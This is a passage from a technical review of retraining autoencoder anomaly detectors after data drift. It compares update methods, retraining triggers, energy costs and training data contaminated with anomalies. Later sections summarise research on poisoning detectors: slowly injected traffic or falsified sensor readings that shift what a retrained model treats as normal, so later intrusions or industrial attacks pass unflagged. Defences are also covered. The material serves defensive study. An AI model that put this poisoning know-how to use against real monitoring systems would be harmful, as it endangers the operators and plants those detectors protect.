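| UNLEARN on OWAD's selection | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| OWAD | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Han and colleagues report that OWAD's AUC was higher than the old model's by 0.09 in 2011 and 0.22 in 2013, which implies that KitNET without an update had an AUC of about 0.79 and then 0.53. Most of the 0.22 gain in 2013 came from plain retraining, which contributed 0.19, while better selection of inputs added 0.02 and protecting the weights added 0.01. UNLEARN, which continues training the old model on its mistakes while protecting its weights, had lost its early gain by 2013.

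Calibration made a larger difference. When the test compared traffic from 2011 and 2012, it missed the shift without calibration (p = 0.13) and detected it with calibration (p = 0.00). Without calibration, the whole method also raised AUC by only 0.02 in 2011 and 0.10 in 2013, less than plain retraining did. Choosing training data from a misleading histogram was worse than the retraining baseline's approach of choosing inputs near the threshold.

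The results for 2013 show that an update can last two years when the data changes little. The large shift in the Kyoto traffic came in 2014. Han and colleagues report that OWAD's lead was clearest in the fourth test period, which is 2014 for this dataset, but they show this only in a chart.

Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. Han and colleagues publish the averages without a spread over repeated runs, and their figures for the log data disagree. OWAD's F1 score in the first log test is 0.82 in one table and 0.89 in another. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, the share of alarms that are real.)

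The log test shows how an update changes the alarms, which AUC cannot show. In the third test period, the old DeepLog model raised 6,585 false alarms and missed 39 anomalies. OWAD's update reduced these counts to 2,519 and 35. UNLEARN reduced the missed anomalies to 26 but increased the false alarms to 7,369.

### Too few labels, and too late

Several methods did worse than the old model when only some of the new data had labels. On the intrusion data, this happened to UNLEARN with labels for 5%, 20% or 40% of the new data, and to CADE, which looks for inputs far from known classes, with 10%. On the logs, it happened to TRANSCENDENT, which selects inputs with low p-values, with 5%. UNLEARN's results at 20% and 40% suggest that adding labels does not steadily make an update safer. Some of these methods overtook OWAD when nearly all the new data had labels.

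Han and colleagues also found that updating earlier gave better results later. In the log test, a model updated in the first period had an F1 score of about 0.65 in the third, while a model updated in the second period scored under 0.45. They suggest that the shift grows with time and becomes harder to correct. However, this is a single comparison, the detector is not an autoencoder, and they describe these logs as extremely irregular. Alternatively, the first period may have resembled the third more than the second did.

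The OWAD paper describes labels for 10% of the new intrusion data as sufficient, which means labelling 5,000 connections a year. This would take 12.5 hours at the pace of the power company's operator, who labelled about 200 log entries in half an hour. It would probably take longer, because the log entries included duplicates. Running OWAD on 100,000 new inputs took only 116 seconds, compared with 975 for CADE and 1,449 for TRANSCENDENT.

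OWAD's strongest result is that it needs far fewer labels. When Han and colleagues updated the login detector in all ten periods, retraining on fully labelled data performed slightly better than OWAD in some periods but needed dozens of times as many labels.

### Schedules and triggers for an autoencoder

*Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to a direct comparison of retraining on a schedule and retraining on a trigger. It studies the monitoring of large computer systems, using two collections of measurements. One has 67 hourly series of traffic to Yahoo services, lasting one to two months. The other, from the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, has 17 series from Amazon servers, with a reading every five minutes for 5 to 17 days.

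The researchers tested five detectors. One was an autoencoder built from LSTM units, which carry information from one time step to the next. Three others transform the series or compare each point with its neighbours, and the fifth is a convolutional network trained on transformed series. The researchers trained each detector on the first half of a series and tested it on the second. They retrained the detectors weekly for the Yahoo data and daily for the server data, using either the full history or a sliding window of constant length.

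The triggered version was tested only on the autoencoder and used FEDD, a drift detector that computes eight statistics of a series, such as its variance and autocorrelation, and compares them with those of an earlier stretch. The table gives the autoencoder's F1 score.

| Data | Never retrained | Full history, scheduled | Full history, triggered | Sliding window, scheduled | Sliding window, triggered |
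|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo traffic | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Amazon servers | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Scheduled retraining was at least as good as triggered retraining in every comparison, and retraining on a sliding window was better than retraining on the full history. With a sliding window, triggered retraining had slightly lower precision than scheduled retraining and a larger drop in recall. On the Yahoo data, the autoencoder found 59% of the anomalies with scheduled retraining, 55% with triggered retraining and 49% with none. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest that the drift detector, FEDD, misses some drifts that matter.

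FEDD reported drift in more than half of the series in the first test period, so the trigger cannot have saved much more than half of the retraining there. The study did not measure computing time because the series were short, so it shows how much a trigger worsens detection but not how much computing time it saves.

The researchers set the threshold to the largest reconstruction error on the training set and reset it at each retraining. The gains may therefore come from a better model, a better threshold, or both. Reporting AUC would have separated the two effects, as would testing a version that kept the old weights and updated only the threshold. A long history is also more likely to contain one very large error that keeps the threshold high, which may explain part of the sliding window's advantage in recall. The researchers assumed they had anomaly labels for the training data and removed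 the anomalies before training the autoencoder, so an operator who retrained every week would have to label a week of new data each time.

Not every detector did better with recent data. Spectral residual, a method for finding unusual points in a transformed series, scored 0.25 on the Yahoo data with its original settings, 0.21 with the full history and 0.19 with a sliding window.

### Why triggers often lose

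Larger experiments with supervised classifiers help explain the result. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations in which the operator could retrain only a few times and each new model took effect after a delay. The classifier was linear and received the correct label after every prediction. Dasari compared retraining on a fixed schedule, retraining when the recent error rate passed a limit, and retraining when ADWIN, a test for change between older and newer errors, detected a change. The table shows accuracy after the drift on artificial streams of 10,000 inputs, with the model frozen between retrainings.

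| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| Error limit | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| ADWIN | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Never retrained | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

The schedule performed best by a clear margin except under recurring drift, where it did worse by a difference that could be due to chance. When new models took effect quickly, the error-limit trigger used an average of 11.7 retrainings on random noise before the drift and had none left afterwards. The ADWIN trigger, by contrast, required strong evidence before retraining and used only 30% of its budget under gradual drift. A long delay before new models took effect raised the error limit's accuracy under abrupt drift from 0.493 to 0.717 because it blocked many of the premature retrainings.

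The delay also affects retraining schedules. Dasari did not let a new retraining start while another was under way. With a delay of 520 inputs and a retraining due every 500, the system skipped every second one, which halved the effective budget. An autoencoder on a daily schedule will miss retrainings in the same way if one inspector must check its training data and the labelling takes 12.5 hours, which is more than one working day.

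In another of Dasari's results, the classifier also learned a little from every input. No policy then did noticeably better than never retraining, and accuracy on the artificial streams was about 0.77 in all cases. This result does not apply to a deployed autoencoder, because the classifier learned from correct labels, which the autoencoder does not receive.

A trigger can also react to drift that does not harm performance. Dasari examined 590,000 card transactions in which 190 of 428 features had shifted, but the classifier did not become consistently worse. In 51 of 54 trial settings, ADWIN still used its whole budget on false alarms before the drift.

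Triggered retraining does not always do worse than scheduled retraining. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found that malware classifiers did about equally well under the two policies, and much better than with no retraining. The result seems to depend on the choice of drift detector, and the operator may not know in advance which detector will work.

### The price of computing

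In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) measured each policy's energy use. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict disk and job failures in three data centre records. Retraining on a sliding window used up to about 25% less energy than retraining on the full history. The two approaches differed in AUC by at most about 1.5 percentage points, and neither was better on all three records.

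A well-chosen trigger reduced energy use further, by about 44% on the Alibaba data but only 6% to 8% on the other two datasets. But poorly chosen triggers reduced accuracy or increased energy use. On the Alibaba data, a test on all features never detected drift, and the AUC stayed at least four points below that of the other retrained models. On the Google data, two sensitive tests triggered retraining so often that they used more energy than the schedule. Running the test took less than 4% of the total energy.

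The best trigger on two of the three records monitored only the features most useful to the random forest for predicting failures. An autoencoder trained on normal data has no such ranking because it never learns which features distinguish failures.

The researchers estimate that the trigger would save only about 1 million joules a year on the Alibaba record (0.28 kilowatt-hours), or a few cents of electricity. A large neural network would use much more energy, but for models of this size, the main expense is the time people spend labeling data.

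### How much new data to wait for

*When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) points out that standard drift detectors signal a change but do not determine whether enough data have been collected since the drift to retrain the model, and proposes a separate test for this.

The best evidence for autoencoders comes from the training-window experiment by Li and colleagues, mentioned earlier. The largest window, 2,000 inputs, performed best by the end. A window of 1,000 was second best, by a clear margin, but adapted considerably sooner. On a machine that records one reading an hour, waiting for 2,000 inputs instead of 1,000 keeps the old model in use for another six weeks.

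### Fresh training, fine-tuning and distillation

Dragoi and colleagues compared three ways of using successive years of Kyoto traffic. They used the small BERT-type language model described earlier and 300,000 connections from each year.

- Fresh training starts a new model on all the years so far.
- Fine-tuning continues training the existing model on each new year.
- Distillation starts a new model on the newest year alone, with a penalty for predictions that differ from those of the previous model.

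The table shows the average AUC over the later test years, first for models trained on data up to 2007 and then for models trained on data up to 2010.

| Method | Up to 2007, tested 2011–2013 | Up to 2007, tested 2014–2015 | Up to 2010, tested 2011–2013 | Up to 2010, tested 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh training | 0.930 | 0.388 | 0.861 | 0.276 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.928 | 0.432 | 0.877 | 0.253 |
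| Distillation | 0.911 | 0.518 | 0.893 | 0.314 |

Dragoi and colleagues emphasise the models trained on data up to 2010, where distillation beat both fine-tuning and fresh training by about 0.03 on average over the five test years. Fine-tuning and fresh training had equal averages, so keeping all the old data brought no benefit over continuing from the old weights.

More surprisingly, three further years of data made every method worse, even though those years were closer to the test period. In most cases, the drop in performance is larger than the difference between the methods. The paper does not explain the drop. A model trained on more varied normal traffic may also predict attacks better, but nobody has tested this here.

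None of these models was trained on data from after the 2014 shift, and all those trained up to 2010 ranked attacks below normal traffic in 2014 and 2015. The experiment therefore compares ways to prepare for drift, not ways to respond to it. Its anomaly score is not a reconstruction error, so for autoencoders it only offers two ideas to test. One is that training on more history can make detection worse, which agrees with the server study. The other is that an old model can guide a new one without stored data, for instance if the new autoencoder is trained to reproduce some of the old one's reconstructions.

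### Replacing the person who labels

*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* aims to avoid manual labelling of new data altogether. Its autoencoder first learns from labelled normal traffic and labelled attacks, so that the internal representations of normal inputs are close together and those of attacks are further away. The method measures how similar each new input's representation is to the average normal one, and labels the input normal or attack, whichever makes that similarity more likely. It then selects inputs much as OWAD does and updates the network on them, with a penalty for changing the similarities that the old network computed between pairs of inputs.

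The paper reports F1 scores up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's, with no manual labels during the update. However, OWAD never learns from attacks, so the comparison favours the new method. In one test, the researchers trained on 2017 traffic and tested on 2019 traffic, which contained few normal connections. To balance the data, they generated artificial ones, which made up 98% of the normal connections.

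The automatic labels also depend on what the old model considers normal, which drift makes outdated. In the two-sensor example, suppose the old model has learned fault A as a known anomaly. After the technician's recalibration, ordinary readings look just like fault A, so the model labels them as anomalies. Readings with fault B now fall on the old diagonal, so the model labels them as normal and they are used to train the updated model.

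## Anomalies that enter the retraining data

When an outdated model labels its own training data, faults can enter the data as normal readings. But *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites earlier work on an industrial testbed where drift between two recording periods made a detector useless until its developers retrained it. An operator without labels therefore has to choose between a model that becomes outdated and one that may learn to reconstruct the anomalies it should catch.

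### How a few anomalies tilt the learned line

A linear autoencoder learns the directions in which its training data vary most. Each reading contributes to the variance in proportion to the square of its distance from the mean, so a few extreme readings can tilt the learned subspace towards them.

In the two-sensor example, suppose again that normal readings have a variance of 1 along the diagonal and 0.01 across it. Fault A, which adds (0.3, −0.3), is too small to do much damage. If 20% of the training readings have this fault, the learned line keeps its direction and moves a fifth of the way towards the faulty readings. Their mean error falls only from 0.095 to 0.063.

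A larger fault that makes one sensor read 4 units too high adds (4, 0), which moves a reading by √8 along the diagonal and √8 across it. If a share η of the training readings have this fault, the learned line tilts away from the diagonal by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 16η(1 − η) / 0.99.

The table shows how 50 such readings affect update windows of different lengths, assuming that the network trains only on the window and reaches its optimum.

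| Window | Share faulty | Tilt | Mean normal error | Mean error of faulty readings | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty readings | 0% | 0° | 0.005 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 4.5° | 0.008 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 18.8° | 0.060 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 10% | 27.7° | 0.119 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| 250 | 20% | 34.4° | 0.174 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

A short retraining window helps a model adapt quickly after drift but makes it more vulnerable to a brief fault. The same 50 faulty readings that barely affect a model trained on a window of 5,000 ruin the ranking of anomaly scores when the window is 250.

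Faulty readings in the retraining window make the threshold fail before the ranking does. When 5% of the readings are faulty, the AUC is still almost perfect, but a threshold at the 99th percentile of the window's errors flags only 1% of the readings, so it catches at most one in five of the faulty ones.

### Accidental contamination

A nonlinear network can learn to reconstruct a rare anomaly without losing much accuracy on normal data, because it has spare capacity. Merrill and Eskandarian (2020), in *Modified Autoencoder Training and Scoring for Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, say the usual assumption that anomalies have higher errors is unreliable when the training data are unlabelled. Merrill's thesis, *Modified Kernel Principal Component Analysis and Autoencoder Approaches to Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2020), adds that a large enough network, trained for long enough, will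 reconstruct even very rare examples. It proposes stopping training early, excluding likely anomalies from the weight updates, and scoring each input by its errors throughout training.

*Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders* (Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl, 2019) tracks how an autoencoder learns to reconstruct anomalies in its training data. The training images showed the digit 0, contaminated with 5% images of the digit 2. At first the error on the 0s fell much faster, because they made up most of the data. After a few hundred passes, the 0s had small errors and the 2s still had large ones, so the 2s dominated the weight updates. The network converged after more than 4,000 passes, by which time it reconstructed both digits about equally well. Stopping after 100 or 1,000 passes preserved a gap between their errors but left the 0s poorly reconstructed.

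Those errors are for the training images. On new images, recall approached 1 and specificity fell towards 0. Contamination alone would have lowered recall, because a network that had learned to reconstruct 2s in general would fail to flag them. The network had probably memorised its training images, which can happen even with clean data, so most new images of either digit had errors above the threshold, which was set at the 90th percentile of the training errors.

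Beggel and colleagues also tested lower contamination rates and a method that removes suspected anomalies during training. The table shows balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and specificity, on new images of the same kind of anomaly that contaminated the training data.

| Method | Contamination | Digit 0, with 2s | T-shirts, with boots | T-shirts, with pullovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 1% | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
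| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.1% | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| With removal | 1% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| With removal | 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The ordinary autoencoder did no better with 0.1% contamination (about six images) than with 1%. It also detected the kind of anomaly in its training data no worse than other kinds. Contamination therefore explains little of its poor performance at these rates. The paper has no result for an ordinary autoencoder trained on clean data. Much of the improvement came from the design of the new network, an adversarial autoencoder, which is trained so that its codes follow a chosen distribution. On the digits with 1% contamination, that network reached 0.91 without removing any training data.

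The removal step excludes images whose codes lie outside the main cluster from further training, and it runs ten times. If each round excludes 2% of the remaining images, the ten rounds exclude about 18%, although at most 5% are anomalies. The method then trains the network to reconstruct the worst of the excluded images badly. This works when normal data form a single compact group, as in quality control. After a drift, however, the first new normal inputs also form a small group far from the rest, so the method could exclude them and train the network to give them high errors.

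Later work supports removing suspected anomalies from the training data when the data do not drift. *A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Fully-Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (2023) tested this on machine-monitoring data, including a fan whose training data were 29% anomalous. Training on the remaining data clearly beat training on all of it, and often matched training on clean data. The framework also worked with an autoencoder on data from turbofan engines.

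### When the detector filters its own training data

The simplest safeguard is to retrain only on inputs that raised no alarm. This requires no labels, but each model's training data then depends on the previous model's mistakes.

Discarding flagged inputs before retraining can raise the false alarm rate even without drift. Suppose the threshold T starts at the 99th percentile of normal errors. Each week, the system discards the flagged inputs, retrains, and resets T to the 99th percentile of the remaining errors. If retraining leaves the errors roughly unchanged, T can only fall, because none of the remaining errors exceeds the old T. After n updates, the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.99^(n + 1), which is 10.5% after ten weeks and 41% after a year.

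Keeping T fixed avoids this problem, but the filter still affects what the network learns. In the two-sensor example, a threshold of 0.033 flags 95% of normal readings after the technician's recalibration. The 5% that pass are those that noise has pushed back towards the old diagonal. If the network retrains only on these, it learns a line about halfway between the old readings and the new ones. It then flags 31% of normal readings, and only 2% after another retraining, so the detector recovers without any labels.

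If the recalibration had been twice as large, only about two readings in a billion would have passed the filter. The network would have had almost nothing to learn from and would have kept flagging nearly every reading. The stream detector VAE4AS failed in a similar way when it excluded all the new normal data from its drift test.

The filter that lets the detector recover after the recalibration also lets it adapt to a lasting fault. Fault A shifts the readings exactly as far as the recalibration does, so if the fault lasts for several weeks, the filter admits the faulty readings at the same pace. After two retrainings, the detector flags only 2% of them. The filter limits how far the range of readings the model treats as normal can shift in one update, but it doesn't limit the total shift over several updates or distinguish a fault from a recalibration.

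If the system instead keeps high-error inputs in the retraining data, the model also adapts to large drifts. But the data then includes brief, extreme anomalies, which tilt the learned subspace most.

### Deliberate contamination of subspace detectors

An attacker can get past such a filter by changing the data slowly. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied this risk for a detector based on principal component analysis, which learns the same subspace as a linear autoencoder. The detector monitored 2004 traffic on Abilene, an American research network, and retrained every week on the previous week's traffic after removing anything it had flagged.

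Rubinstein and colleagues simulated an attacker who added traffic during the training week to make a later flood of traffic look normal. The extra traffic raised the variance on the route the flood would take, which tilted the learned subspace towards that route. When the attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, a 10% increase in average traffic raised the share of missed attacks about tenfold, to 38%. Larger increases eventually raised it above 90%. Rubinstein and colleagues consider that level of knowledge unrealistic, but an attacker who knew only the traffic on one link also did fairly well.

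Spreading the contamination over several weeks was as effective and required far less extra traffic. The researchers tested this on simulated traffic that stayed stable from week to week, because the six months of real data drifted too much for the detector to work consistently even without an attacker. The slow attack therefore worked under conditions that favoured the detector, but nobody measured its effect when combined with real drift.

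Their defence replaced variance with a measure of spread based on medians, and changed the threshold rule to suit heavy-tailed errors. In the two-sensor example, if 10% of readings have the larger fault, the standard deviation across the diagonal rises from 0.1 to 0.85, while a median-based estimate rises only to about 0.11. The new detector performed almost as well as the original on clean data and much better on contaminated data.

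Zhou and Paffenroth, in *Anomaly Detection with Robust Deep Autoencoders* (2017), separated outliers from the rest of the data while training the autoencoder. However, robust training fits the model to whatever makes up most of the data. After an abrupt drift, a four-week training window holds mostly old data for the first two weeks, so a robust method tends to treat the new normal data as outliers during that time.

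### Deliberate contamination of retrained autoencoders

Kravchik and colleagues tested autoencoders that monitor industrial equipment and retrain regularly on data that raised no alarm. Their data came from a small water treatment plant built for research in Singapore. The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector, could falsify one water-level sensor, and wanted the detector to accept a later false reading that could make a tank overflow or run dry.

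Contamination hid all seven of the chosen attacks when the network reconstructed two consecutive readings at a time. With 30 readings, it hid six and usually required much more false data. Earlier the same year, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) had reported that a detector on data from the same plant resisted contamination for all ten relevant attacks. The later experiments suggest that such results depend heavily on the settings. Most of these experiments used a threshold of 0.2, although 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on the same data. Halving the threshold to 0.1 made many contamination attempts fail. The researchers in the later experiments also had to simulate the attacks on recorded data, so the plant never responded to the false readings.

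*Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* (2022), by the same group, used a simulated chemical plant that did respond. Contamination reduced alerts during four attacks from 276 to 0, 349 to 71, 73 to 0 and 133 to 0. The remaining 71 came just before the plant shut down, too late to be useful.

Deliberately contaminating the retraining data was also difficult. In tests on artificial signals, an attacker often needed several times as much false data as the original training set contained. Ordinary drift could undo the effect during such a long attack, and an operator would have more time to notice it. With unlimited time, though, the attacker could make the model accept almost any reading within the network's output range.

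### Protecting the update

Kravchik and colleagues tested three defences. The first was a lower threshold, which leaves less room for harmless drift and may cause false alarms on other equipment. The second was to reconstruct longer sequences, which reduced the F1 score only from 0.846 with single readings to 0.828 with 30. The third was to run two autoencoders with different sequence lengths and raise an alarm if either flagged the input. In tests on artificial signals, it took 62 contaminated sequences to defeat the pair, compared with eight and five for the individual autoencoders. A smaller attack took 12, compared with five and three.

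A second detector with a different design may help more. In the 2022 study, contamination designed for an autoencoder failed against a convolutional network in all 70 configurations. But the attacker had not targeted that network, and the network's errors on the attack fell by a similar amount, so an attacker who knew about both detectors might still succeed.

**A trusted set of old normal data** gives limited protection. Kravchik and colleagues included the last part of the original training data in every retraining, and contamination still succeeded. When they instead drew a fixed number of samples at random from the old and new data, the attacker needed more contamination, but the overall findings were the same. Testing the updated model on trusted normal data would not have exposed the problem, because the experiments required the contaminated model to raise no alarms on clean data. A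 better check is to insert artificial faults into trusted data after every update, as the CMS physicists did to set their threshold, and see whether the new model still flags them. This would reveal the drop in the tilt example, where the mean error of the faulty readings falls from 4.0 to 0.34 in the shortest window. The check can find only the kinds of fault that the operator thought to insert.

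Comparing an updated model with **a frozen reference model** shows how far the updated model has moved, even if each step was small. After the two filtered retrainings in the two-sensor example, the updated model flags 2% of current readings, while a frozen copy still flags 95%. The gap shows that the definition of normal has changed, but either a recalibration or a lasting fault A would produce the same gap. Someone has to inspect a sample of the readings to tell which occurred, as people do in OWAD before the model trains on them. Kravchik and colleagues did not test a frozen reference, so there is no measurement of how much contamination it would expose in practice.

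**Delayed updates** give the operator time to remove anomalies before the network trains on them. If the network trains on each week's data four weeks later, investigators can remove any intrusion they find in the meantime. However, after an abrupt drift, the network also gets no new normal data for four weeks.
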